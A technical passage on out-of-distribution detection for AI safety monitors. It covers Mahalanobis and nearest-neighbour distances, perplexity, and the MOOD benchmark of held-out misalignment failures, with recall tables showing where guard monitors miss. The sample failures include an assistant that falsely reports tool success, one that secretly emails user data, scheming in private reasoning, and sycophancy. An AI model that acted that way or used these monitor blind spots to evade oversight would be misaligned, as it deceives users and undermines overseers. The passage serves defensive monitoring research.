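Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions, the centroid is at the origin, and the reference data have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, with no correlation between them. The standard deviations are then 2 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) is 3 units from the centroid, which is 1.5 standard deviations along the first axis, so its Mahalanobis distance is √(9/4) = 1.5. The point (0, 1.5) is only 1.5 units away, but that is 3 standard deviations along the second axis, so its Mahalanobis distance is √(2.25/0.25) = 3. The second point is therefore more unfamiliar by Mahalanobis distance, although the first is more unfamiliar by Euclidean distance. Ren and colleagues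 leave out the square root, which changes the numbers but not the ranking.

The formula treats the reference data as one Gaussian, a cloud that thins out evenly from its centre when measured in standard deviations. The resulting distance can also depend heavily on the embedding's length. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) shows that unfamiliar inputs with short embeddings can escape detection, and that dividing every embedding by its length before computing the distance makes them easier to detect.

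**Relative Mahalanobis distance** compares the reference set with a broad background collection, such as text from the web. The developer fits a second Gaussian to the background and subtracts the squared distance to it:

RMD(z) = D²(z) − D₀²(z)

Suppose the background has the same centroid as the reference data in the example, with variances of 4 and 2.25. The point (3, 0) now scores 2.25 − 2.25 = 0, because deviations along the first axis are equally common in both collections. The point (0, 1.5) scores 9 − 1 = 8. The subtraction removes ordinary variation that doesn't help determine whether a text belongs to the reference set. But it can also hide an output unlike either collection. The point (20, 0) is ten standard deviations from the shared centroid in both collections and still scores 100 − 100 = 0.

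**Nearest-neighbour distance** needs no centroid. The detector measures the distance from z to every stored embedding, sorts the results and returns the k-th smallest:

r(z) = |z − z₍ₖ₎|

Developers often normalise all the embeddings to length 1 first, as Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024) do in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*. Nearest-neighbour distance works with reference data of any shape, but the result depends on k, the number of neighbours considered. With k = 1, a single unsafe text included in the reference set by mistake makes similar texts look familiar. With k = 1,000, a legitimate use with only 200 stored examples looks distant, since most of its nearest neighbours belong to other uses. A fixed threshold also treats dense and sparse regions alike. The local outlier factor, one of the scores in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language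 Models* (2025), addresses this by comparing how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are.

The table gives the memory each measure needs for 40,000 reference examples and embeddings of 1,024 numbers, at four bytes per number.

| Measure | What it stores | Memory | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine to centroid | One mean | 4 KB | One direction, equal spread around it |
| Mahalanobis | Mean and covariance | 4.2 MB | One Gaussian |
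| Relative Mahalanobis | Two means and covariances | 8.4 MB | Two Gaussians and a suitable background |
| Nearest neighbour | Every embedding | 164 MB | Enough examples of each familiar use |

None of these measures is always best. Ghosal and colleagues tested image classifiers with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and found an average AUROC of 0.853 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.803 for Mahalanobis distance. *Mahalanobis++* reports that Mahalanobis distance on normalised embeddings outperformed both nearest-neighbour and cosine scores in every case considered.

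### Covariance shrinkage and the trouble with many dimensions

A covariance matrix estimated from too few examples makes Mahalanobis distance unreliable. With 250 reference examples and 1,024 dimensions, the examples vary in at most 249 directions. The estimated variance in the other 775 is zero, so the matrix has no inverse and the formula can't be used. With somewhat more examples than dimensions, the inverse exists, but some variance estimates are far too small. If the estimate for one direction is 0.0001, a shift of 0.1 in that direction counts as ten standard deviations.

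Covariance shrinkage mixes the estimate with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

Σ′ = (1 − λ)Σ + λvI

Here v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number between 0 and 1. In the two-dimensional example, v is 2.125, so setting λ = 0.1 changes the variances from 4 and 0.25 to 3.81 and 0.44. The distance of (3, 0) rises from 1.5 to 1.54, and that of (0, 1.5) falls from 3 to 2.27. With λ = 1, both variances are equal and the ranking is the same as with Euclidean distance. The developer therefore wants enough shrinkage to suppress the errors in the smallest variances without erasing real differences in spread.

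*TrajGuard* uses principal component analysis (PCA) to project the activations onto the directions of greatest variance, then applies shrinkage. Saghir reduces each input to nine features before fitting the covariance to 200 to 250 examples, and adds 0.001 to every variance. Using fewer dimensions makes the covariance estimate more stable, but PCA discards the directions in which familiar data vary least. In the worked example, keeping only the first axis would give the more anomalous point, (0, 1.5), a distance of zero.

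Even with a perfect covariance matrix, small harmless deviations add up across many directions and can hide a large deviation in one. For Gaussian data with d dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary example averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). With 1,024 dimensions, the average is 1,024 and the standard deviation is 45. If an otherwise ordinary output deviates by six standard deviations in one direction, its squared distance rises by only about 36, which is less than one standard deviation of the normal variation. The same deviation would be easy to detect in two dimensions, where the average and standard deviation are both 2.

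Nearest neighbours also become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Ghosal and colleagues consider 50,000 points spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube that holds ten of these points on average needs sides of only 0.014 in two dimensions, but 0.9958 in 2,048 dimensions, where it covers nearly the full range of every dimension. Real embeddings are not spread evenly and often vary mainly in far fewer directions, so this example overstates the difficulty. Still, when Ghosal and colleagues trained an image classifier to base each class on a small subset of its features, the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar fell from 47% to 31% on average. They found that too small a subset hurts, because it loses information that separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

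### Detecting unfamiliar summaries and translations

Ren and colleagues applied these distances to both the inputs and outputs of language models. They fine-tuned PEGASUS to summarise, using BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. Their translator was a smaller model trained on English and French sentence pairs, mostly used for news. Each model has an encoder that reads the source text and a decoder that writes the output. The researchers averaged the encoder's last-layer activations over the source tokens to get an input embedding, and the decoder's over the output tokens to get an output embedding.

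The researchers then fitted a Gaussian to each kind of embedding. For the summariser, they used 10,000 BBC articles for the input Gaussian and the human-written summaries of those articles for the output Gaussian. The background for relative Mahalanobis distance came from 10,000 web pages. Web pages have no reference summaries, so the researchers used the model's own summaries of them. They note that this also helps because summaries of unfamiliar pages often have the faults they want to detect. The background therefore partly consists of the model's own failures, which makes the method similar to a two-reference detector. For translation, they used 100,000 sentence pairs for each Gaussian.

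The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing summaries of BBC articles from summaries of other material. Perplexity is the baseline that uses the model's own confidence, and the last row gives the result for a logistic regression trained to separate reference embeddings from background ones.

| Score on the output | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Forum threads | Chats |
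|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.860 | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0.926 | 0.968 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Logistic regression | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Perplexity did worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles because the model was more confident about them than about the familiar BBC articles. One limitation of the nearest-neighbour result is that the researchers took k = 1,000 from earlier work on images and did not tune it for text. Logistic regression had the highest AUROC on most sets, but it gave news from other publishers similar scores to chats. Relative Mahalanobis distance placed other news between BBC articles and chats, which is more useful to a developer who wants to accept slightly unfamiliar inputs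 and reject very unfamiliar ones.

Subtracting the background helped most when the researchers scored inputs. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, the AUROC rose from 0.651 with plain Mahalanobis distance to 0.828 with the relative version. In translation, the relative distance on inputs had an AUROC of 0.957 for verses of the Koran and 0.943 for Reddit comments, but only 0.389 for legal texts. Legal texts shared more words with the training data than any other unfamiliar set, which may explain why they looked familiar. The model also translated them better than any other set, so a developer who wants to stop bad translations could let legal texts through with little harm.

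### Using the distance to withhold poor outputs

Ren and colleagues next tested whether the distance could predict the quality of an output, so that a system could withhold the worst ones. Three crowd workers rated each of 400 summaries from 1 to 5, with 100 each from the BBC, CNN/Daily Mail, Reddit and chat datasets. They then compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

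| Score | BBC only | All four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative Mahalanobis on outputs | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both, by summing percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

The distance was almost useless for telling good summaries of BBC articles from bad ones. Its advantage appeared when the sets were mixed, partly because the summariser did much worse on Reddit stories and chats than on news. Perplexity, by contrast, worked better on BBC articles (τ = 0.256) than on chats (τ = 0.068). The researchers combined the two scores by adding each summary's percentile ranks. When they withheld the summaries with the worst combined scores, those of chats and Reddit stories were removed first, and nearly all the BBC, CNN and Daily Mail summaries remained until more than 30% of the total was withheld.

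The combined score caught a failed summary of a CNN or Daily Mail article about a man who found a skull-shaped crisp. The model's entire summary was "All images are copyrighted", which received the lowest possible human rating and one of the three worst combined scores for that set. A distance detector is well suited to this kind of fault because the output looks nothing like a BBC summary.

Combining the scores also helped in translation, where an automatic measure of quality replaced the human ratings. Over all the data, τ was 0.286 for perplexity, 0.195 for the relative distance on inputs and 0.361 for the two together. When used alone to choose which translations to keep, the distance outperformed perplexity only if the system withheld more than 65% of them. None of these experiments measured harm.

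### When familiar text forms several clusters

Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) object in *RAINPROOF* that a single Gaussian describes text-generation data poorly. A classifier can give each class its own Gaussian, but a text generator has no obvious classes, and its data may form several clusters.

Fitting a single Gaussian to reference outputs that form separate clusters can make an unfamiliar output look familiar. Suppose an assistant writes only recipes and legal letters, in equal numbers. Along one direction, the recipes centre on −5 and the letters on 5, each with a variance of 1. A single Gaussian has its mean at 0, where there are no examples, and a variance of 26. A typical recipe then has a Mahalanobis distance of 5/√26, or about 0.98. A text at 0 that resembles neither kind has a distance of zero, so the detector scores it as the most familiar text possible. A nearest-neighbour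 detector would flag it, because the closest stored examples are several units away.

Darrin and colleagues support the objection with only two plots of encoder activations from a French translation model, one for German data and one for Spanish data. Projected onto two dimensions, the activations form several clusters. These are embeddings of the source sentences, so the plots don't show that the generated translations also form clusters. Ren and colleagues' high AUROC on summaries suggests that a single Gaussian can work well enough when a model does one narrow task. A general assistant has many more kinds of familiar output, so the objection should matter more there.

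Darrin and colleagues' own detector averages the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next word over the whole output, then finds the most similar stored average. This amounts to a nearest-neighbour method that needs no access to activations. The researchers compared it with Mahalanobis distance on source inputs. In the table, language shifts are inputs such as Catalan sentences given to a Spanish translator, and domain shifts are inputs such as medical or parliamentary text.

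| Test | Mahalanobis AUROC | Nearest stored probabilities AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Language shifts | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Domain shifts | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Dialogue shifts | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Mahalanobis distance was better on languages and worse on the other two, which isn't evidence that clusters generally make it perform badly. The best result on languages, 0.95, came from a version that uses no reference set and instead measures how far each next-word distribution is from uniform.

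Both detectors recognised unfamiliar text, but the more important result is that rejecting it did not improve the translations that remained. Each detector's threshold was set to reject about 20% of familiar inputs, and translation quality was measured with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. On domain shifts, Mahalanobis distance rejected 63% of the unfamiliar inputs, and the average BLEU of the remaining translations went from 43.3 to 43.1. The detector based on stored probabilities also rejected 63%, but the average fell to 37.4, so it had mostly removed sentences that the model translated well.

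A developer who suspects that the reference outputs form clusters can fit one Gaussian per known task and measure the distance to the closest one, or use nearest-neighbour distance instead. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measures the distances to a safe mean and an unsafe mean in a guard model's activations, and takes the smaller. It uses one covariance for both means and still treats all safe text as one cluster.

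### Results on newer language models

The summariser and the translator were specialised models, and it was obvious what kind of input counted as familiar. Later work applied these distances to general-purpose language models, with much weaker results. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists Mahalanobis distance on hidden activations as a method for estimating uncertainty. Agnimo and colleagues then tested 46 such methods on responses from three open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The models had to answer from supplied documents, answer short factual questions, write long factual answers, and refuse questions about things that don't exist.

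Mahalanobis distance and its relative version each ranked among the five worst methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated answer need not have unusual activations, because it comes from the same model as a correct one. The fitting may also have contributed, since they used 1,000 training queries per task, which is few for activations with at least 4,096 dimensions. They acknowledge that the layer, the background data and the method of reducing dimensions could all matter. All three models date from 2023, and the study tested for hallucination rather than harm. By the same reasoning, though, a harmful answer in the model's ordinary style need not have unusual activations either.

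*Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) uses the prompt instead of a stored reference set. It compares the activations of the prompt's tokens with those of the response's tokens and treats a larger distance as a sign of hallucination. This method suits models that should stick to the documents in their prompts. It would be a poor test of safety on its own, since a harmful answer to a harmful request can be close to the prompt.

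The distance can also fail when the features help distinguish harmful inputs from ordinary ones, as Saghir's experiments on inputs to recent small language models show. Saghir used nine features that describe how a model's activations change from layer to layer as it reads an input. On hateful and ordinary tweets of similar length, a linear classifier trained on labels reached an AUROC of 0.644 with these features. The Mahalanobis distance from ordinary tweets scored 0.444 with the same features, so it tended to rank hateful tweets as slightly more typical than ordinary ones.

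Saghir explains the reversal by splitting a group's average squared distance from the reference centroid into the squared distance between the two centroids and the group's spread around its own centroid. With nine features, new safe inputs might have a squared distance between centroids near 0 and a spread of 9, for an average of 9. If unsafe inputs have a squared distance between centroids of 2 but a spread of only 5, their average is 7, and they look more familiar even though their centroid is farther away. The hateful tweets followed this pattern. When Saghir expanded them around their own centroid until their spread matched that of ordinary tweets, the AUROC rose to 0.545. The same adjustment lowered the AUROC for spam from 0.742 to 0.636, because spam was more spread out than ordinary messages. The adjustment requires labels, so it helps to explain the failure but can't correct a one-reference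 detector.

### Inspecting a score

A reviewer who receives a flagged output will want to know what made its score high. For Mahalanobis distance, the developer can split the squared distance into one contribution per direction:

D²(z) = Σⱼ [ vⱼ · (z − μ) ]² / λⱼ

The vⱼ are the principal directions of the reference data, each at right angles to the others, and λⱼ is the variance along direction j. The developer computes the directions once, then squares each output's deviation along each direction and divides it by the variance in that direction. In the worked example, these terms give the point (3, 1.5) a squared distance of 2.25 + 9 = 11.25, and 80% of it comes from the second direction. The reviewer can read the reference texts at the two extremes of that direction to see what it might mean. If one end holds formal letters and the other casual chat, the output probably has an unusual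 tone.

This often fails to give a clear answer, because a direction can mix several properties and a high score may come from hundreds of small contributions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* includes two scores that could be easier to interpret. Both use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One score is a Mahalanobis distance that treats the features as independent, so each feature adds separately to the score. The other counts the active features that never occurred in the trusted data, and a reviewer could look through those features.

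Ren and colleagues measure how much each sentence contributes to a text's score by removing one sentence at a time and recomputing the score. In a news article that contained stray tweets with emojis, the tweets raised the score and the main text lowered it. The method needs one extra pass per sentence, and it can miss a problem that only appears when two sentences are read together.

A reviewer can also look at the nearest reference examples. Darrin and colleagues show this for Catalan sentences given to a translation model trained on Spanish. For the Catalan for "Australia isn't Austria", the nearest example was "La vida no es fácil", Spanish for "Life is not easy", which has a similar structure. The model's translation was nearly right, with only the word for Australia left in Catalan. For a sentence about working until ten at night, the nearest example was an unrelated Spanish idiom,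 and the model copied the Catalan. These neighbours faithfully explain a detector's score only if the detector uses them. A detector based on a single Gaussian never compares an output with individual examples, so the neighbours would show what the output resembles but not how the detector reached its score.

Neither method shows whether an output is dangerous. For the medical answer with a tenfold dose, the nearest examples may be correct medical answers, and there may be no direction that stands out. For the joke in Swahili, both methods could correctly identify the language as the cause of the alarm, but the reviewer would still have to read the joke to know that it is harmless.

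## Adding a distance score to a safety classifier

A distance score only measures how unfamiliar an output is, so it makes sense to pair it with a guard model, which estimates whether the output is dangerous. Each can catch failures that the other misses.

### Joining the two scores

Feng and colleagues add the scores together:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

S_guard is the guard model's logit, an unbounded number that is higher when the model estimates a higher probability that the conversation is unsafe. S_OOD is the distance or another measure of unfamiliarity, and λ is its weight. λ has to correct for scale, because Mahalanobis distances in these experiments typically range from 50 to 100 and the logits are much smaller.

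The next table uses invented numbers to show what the weight does. The first two conversations are safe, and the threshold must be high enough to let both pass.

| Conversation | Guard logit | Distance | Sum, λ = 0 | Sum, λ = 0.1 | Sum, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | −4 | 55 | −4 | 1.5 | 51 |
| Oddly worded letter | −2 | 70 | −2 | 5 | 68 |
| Threat of a familiar kind | 3 | 55 | 3 | 8.5 | 58 |
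| False claim that a tool call succeeded | −3 | 90 | −3 | 6 | 87 |

With λ = 0, the monitor catches the threat but misses the false claim. With λ = 1, it catches the false claim but misses the threat, because the letter's distance raises the threshold to 68. With λ = 0.1, it catches both.

Feng and colleagues choose the largest λ that does not reduce recall, at a 1% false positive rate, on unsafe conversations of familiar kinds. In the example, the threat stays above the letter as long as λ is below 1/3, so the rule would pick a value just under that. The rule uses no unfamiliar failures. If it did, the tests would no longer show how the monitor handles failures its developers did not foresee.

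When the two scores are summed, a very low guard logit can cancel a large distance, so the sum can miss something that the distance detector alone would flag. A developer could instead give each detector its own threshold, but the two would then have to split the allowed false-alarm rate. In Feng and colleagues' tests, halving the guard model's allowed rate from 1% to 0.5% lowered its average recall from 38.8% to 33.7%. A separate distance detector would have to make up that loss before the pair could outperform the guard model alone.

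### The MOOD benchmark

Developers train off-the-shelf guard models on huge safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to these models. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by training their own guard models on deliberately narrow data and testing them on failures they left out of that data. They call the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

The guard models' training set has 85,164 labelled conversations. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of requests to an assistant. A language model wrote responses with different levels of harmful intent. A second model rated how harmful each response was, and that rating determined the label. Each of the seven held-out test sets contains a different kind of misaligned conversation.

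| Failure | Conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 583 | A question in cipher about sabotaging an airliner's navigation |
| Tool-call deception, missing tools | 1,458 | The assistant reports a failed playlist call as a success |
| Tool-call deception, hidden calls | 1,488 | Asked whether 17 is prime, the assistant first emails the user's data to someone |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | A database query that lets an attacker insert commands |
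| Scheming | 1,006 | The assistant's private reasoning plans to lure an angry driver onto the roadside |
| Extreme sycophancy | 2,203 | Praise for a user who claims to have murdered 13 people |
| Controlling | 1,499 | Advice to lie about a lost receipt and make a scene in the shop |

The first four sets have unusual prompts, while the last three pair ordinary prompts with unusual responses. The monitors always score the whole conversation. MOOD also includes 2,160 safe and 784 unsafe familiar conversations, and 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili.

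The guards' base models were probably pretrained on text about most of these failures. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a guard model learns what counts as unsafe mainly in later training. The narrow training also means the results can't be used to estimate the recall of a commercial guard model.

To check for leakage, Feng and colleagues wrote a description of what makes each test set unusual and had a language model judge whether sampled conversations matched it. Between 92.8% and 100% of the test conversations did. In the training data, the rate was at most 4%, except that 7.8% of the guard models' training conversations matched the description of "controlling". They attribute most of the training-data matches to errors by the judge, but the three errors they print are all test conversations that the judge wrongly marked as not matching. If some of the 7.8% are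 real matches, the "controlling" set is partly familiar, which would fit the guard model's unusually high recall on it. They also found that the test and training conversations overlap considerably in length and reading difficulty, so neither is enough to identify the failures.

At a 1% false positive rate, about 22 of the 2,160 familiar safe conversations determine how high each monitor's threshold must be.

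### Recall by type of failure

The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
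| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven held-out sets | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which every version catches about 91% of the time. The last row leaves them out. Recall on the remaining, unforeseen failures is lower, but adding both scores raises it slightly more, by 7.9 percentage points instead of 6.9.

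Most of the gain comes from jailbreaks and scheming. The scheming conversations include the assistant's private reasoning, which states the harmful plan outright in the published example, so a monitor without access to that reasoning would probably do worse. Every combination catches less than 10% of each kind of tool-call deception and of the insecure code. A second detector is most needed for these failures, because the guard model misses nearly all of them.

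The result for Mahalanobis distance depends heavily on which activations it uses. With the guard model's activations at the last token, average recall is 44.8%. Averaging the activations over all tokens, taking their maximum, or using the original pretrained model gives 39.3% to 40.6%, barely better than the guard model alone. In contrast, Chen and colleagues found that averaging over tokens helped their text classifier. Feng and colleagues point out that a guard model learns to make its decision at the last token. However, they compared these options by recall on the held-out sets. If that comparison guided their choice of activations, the 44.8% may be somewhat optimistic, even though they didn't use those sets to choose λ.

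The gain also depends on the threshold. Adding Mahalanobis distance raises average recall from 33.7% to only 34.9% at a false positive rate of 0.5%, but from 44.1% to 56.3% at a rate of 2%. A developer who can tolerate very few false positives may gain little from adding the distance. The appendix that reports these figures gives average recall as 43.1% at a 1% false positive rate, while the main results give 44.8%, so small differences are weak evidence.

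### Perplexity, ensembles and written instructions

Perplexity is usually defined as

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

where T is the number of tokens and p is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the earlier ones. Feng and colleagues fine-tune a language model to predict safe conversations, so a high perplexity suggests that a conversation is unlike them.

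A short calculation shows why adding perplexity works for flattery and fails for tool-call deception. Suppose a reply has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, for a perplexity of 2. If four tokens instead have a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises only to 2.16. If 60 tokens have a probability of 0.1, it rises to 3.24, even though each of the 60 is much less surprising than each of the four. On the two tool-call sets, adding perplexity reduced the guard model's already very low recall. This can happen because a score that doesn't separate these failures from safe text can still raise the combined scores of some safe conversations, which raises the threshold.

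The researchers also trained five guard models and used the highest of their five scores, hoping that the scores would differ on unfamiliar conversations. Average recall was 37.1%, slightly below the 38.8% of a single guard model. The five scores were highly correlated, so when one guard model missed a failure, the others usually missed it too. With Qwen2.5 7B, another open model, the ensemble caught slightly more failures than a single guard model, 33.5% compared with 32.0%.

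Finally, they trained models to follow instructions in general, gave them a written set of rules, and asked them to score how well each conversation complied. The Gemma 2 9B version caught only 18.2% on average, and the versions built on the other five models caught nothing, because a few safe conversations scored so poorly that the threshold became too extreme for most or all unsafe ones to reach. Yet the 9B version caught 14.7% of the hidden tool calls, more than any other method tested on that model. A model that can apply a written rule may be better than a distance score at detecting this kind of deception.

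### Leaving the safe-unsafe axis

To see when adding Mahalanobis distance helps, Feng and colleagues projected the activations of a guard model built on Qwen2.5 32B onto their main directions of variation. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. The sycophantic and controlling conversations lay near this line, and adding the distance increased recall on them by only 12% and 7% relative to the guard model alone. The tool-call and insecure-code conversations lay far from the line and had the largest relative gains.

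Relative gains are misleading here because recall on those sets started at or near zero. Recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, which is an infinite relative gain, but the monitor still missed almost all of it. Recall rose from 32.0% to 54.2% on jailbreaks and from 24.8% to 43.4% on scheming, which are much more useful improvements. The plot supports the idea that distance adds information when a conversation leaves the safe-unsafe axis, but the monitor clearly does not catch every conversation that does.

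Many failures did not look unfamiliar in the plot. Feng and colleagues suggest that a guard model can discard distinctions that were irrelevant to its training data. Li and colleagues describe the same weakness in detectors built on supervised models. If every function call in the training set succeeded and was safe, nothing in training required the guard model to represent the difference between a true report and a false one.

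### Larger models and more varied training data

Guard models in the Qwen2.5 family improved with size, both alone and with the added scores. Without the scores, average recall was 29.3% with 1.5 billion parameters, 32.0% with 7 billion and 36.0% with 32 billion. Adding both scores to the smallest model raised its recall to 36.7%. Feng and colleagues report that a small guard model with these detectors can match or beat one about 20 times larger without them.

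The Gemma results don't support this as a general rule. The 2-billion-parameter guard model with both scores reached 34.8% recall, while the 27-billion-parameter guard model alone reached 40.4%. Adding both scores to the largest model raised its recall only to 40.8%, below the 45.7% that the 9-billion-parameter model reached with both. The researchers suspect they trained the 27-billion-parameter model poorly because they used the same settings for every size.

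A developer could also try to improve the guard model by training it on more kinds of failure. For each of the seven held-out sets, Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on the original data plus the other six sets, then tested it on the one left out. With Gemma 2 9B, recall on hidden tool calls rose from 2.8% to 40.7%, on missing tools from 0.6% to 30.7%, and on scheming from 37.1% to 81.6%. Averaged over the seven sets, recall was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the guard model trained only on the original data with both scores added.

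Some of this improvement came from similarity between the test sets, especially the two kinds of tool-call deception. To account for this, the researchers compared each broadly trained guard model with six others, each trained on one of the extra sets, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. The broadly trained models did much better on scheming and hidden tool calls, but about the same or worse on most other sets. The researchers conclude that varied data does not reliably help with new failures. However, the comparison may favor the group of six, because six monitors with a 1% false positive rate each can together raise false alarms on up to 6% of safe conversations. Both approaches missed nearly all insecure code, with recall of 1.9% after broader training and 1.8% with Mahalanobis distance. The two approaches can also be combined, though a distance score might add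 less to a broadly trained guard model.

### The cost in harmless conversations

The 1% false positive rate applies only to familiar safe conversations. The Swahili set shows what happens to harmless ones that are unfamiliar.

| Monitor, Gemma 2 9B | Average recall | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
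| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, 20 Swahili examples added | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Perplexity provides most of the improvement in recall that Mahalanobis distance does, with about a ninth of the false alarms. It may be the better choice for an assistant with users in many languages, unless the developer can add safe examples in those languages to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data. Feng and colleagues added 20 such examples for Swahili, which reduced the false positive rate to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%.

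Twenty examples can have such a large effect because Mahalanobis distance is measured in standard deviations, and even a few very distant points greatly increase the standard deviation in their direction. If a share p of the reference data is Swahili, the centre of the Swahili examples can be at most about 1/√p standard deviations from the overall mean in that direction, however far apart the languages were originally. For 20 examples in a reference set of 50,000, the limit is about 50 standard deviations.

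The fix is easy when a developer knows which harmless novelty to expect, as the researchers did with the language in this test. Every other harmless novelty, such as a new file format or a new professional use, would require its own examples, and someone would have to confirm that those examples are safe. A later section covers such changes in the data.

### A million conversations

Suppose an assistant has a million conversations, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are unsafe. If the monitor with both scores catches 45.7% of the unsafe conversations and flags 1% of the 999,000 safe ones, it raises 457 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 4.4%, or about one in 23.

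The guard model alone would raise 388 true alarms and as many false alarms as the combined monitor. Adding the scores therefore catches more unsafe conversations without raising more false alarms, provided that all safe conversations are of a familiar kind. Suppose instead that 2% of the safe ones, or 19,980, are in an unfamiliar language that the monitor treats as it treated Swahili. The other 979,020 still produce about 9,790 false alarms.

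| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 388 | 9,790 | 26 |
| With perplexity | 431 | 11,968 | 29 |
| With both | 457 | 29,331 | 65 |
| With Mahalanobis, 20 Swahili examples added | 448 | 11,309 | 26 |

The monitor with both scores catches 69 more unsafe conversations than the guard model alone but raises 19,541 more false alarms, or about 283 for each additional catch. After the developer adds 20 examples of the language, the Mahalanobis version catches 60 more unsafe conversations than the guard model alone at about the same precision.

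These counts assume that the unsafe conversations resemble an equal mixture of MOOD's eight unsafe sets. If they were all tool-call deceptions of the missing-tools kind, the monitor with both scores would catch about seven of the 1,000.

### Blocking, reviewing or logging

Blocking every flagged conversation would make little sense at a precision of 4.4%, let alone the 1.5% of the second case. It would refuse about 1% of familiar, harmless conversations and nearly all harmless conversations in an unfamiliar language. Anthropic's experience suggests that this is far too many. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an earlier classifier system was less useful because of its 0.38% refusal rate on production traffic and the amount of computing it needed. The newer system flags 0.05%. MOOD is too small to measure how a distance score performs at that rate, because 0.05% of its 2,160 safe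 test conversations is about one.

False alarms do less harm with human review, but the review takes many hours. At five minutes per alarm, the 10,447 alarms in the first case would take about 870 hours, and the 29,788 in the second about 2,480. Review may also come too late. A reviewer can correct a false claim about a playlist the next day, but can't take back a user's data after the AI has emailed it to a stranger.

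Developers can reduce both problems with a cascade, in which a cheap monitor checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate one. An early version of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* sends about 10% of traffic to its second classifier. The researchers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attacks, since a false alarm at this stage only adds computation. Even with the unfamiliar language, the monitor with both scores would send only about 3% of conversations to the next stage, so its precision is adequate for this role.

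The second check must recognise what the first one found. Another guard model trained on the same data would probably miss the false claim about the playlist, since the original caught only 0.6% of such cases. A language model with written instructions to compare tool results with the assistant's claims might do better, but this is far from certain, since the instructed model caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls.

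Distance scores also need a different cascade from the one in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026). The first stage of that cascade is a probe trained to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. It accepts prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. The language model checks less than 10% of prompts, and the combination misses fewer attacks than the language model does alone. A high probe score is direct evidence of harm, but a very large distance may only mean that a conversation is in Swahili, so a developer using distance scores should send the most extreme cases to the second check as well.

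Logging is the least disruptive response and suits a detector whose precision is still unknown. The developer can add the harmless logged cases to the reference set and label the harmful ones for the guard model's next training run. Broader training improved recall so much in MOOD that finding new failures to train on may be one of the most valuable uses of a distance score. But logging alone does not prevent harm during the conversation.

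### Monitoring in deployed systems

A search of system cards and technical reports from 2026 found no deployed monitor that uses a distance or novelty score. Most of the monitors that developers describe are either classifiers trained to recognise particular harms or language models that judge a conversation against written policies.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several safety classifiers. One set reads the model's activations in higher-risk uses. If it detects signs of harmful content, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to block it. Another system first identifies conversations about biology or cybersecurity, then passes them to a language model that assigns the response to a risk category, if any applies. Because the first stage selects by topic, an unfamiliar failure on another topic would not reach the second.

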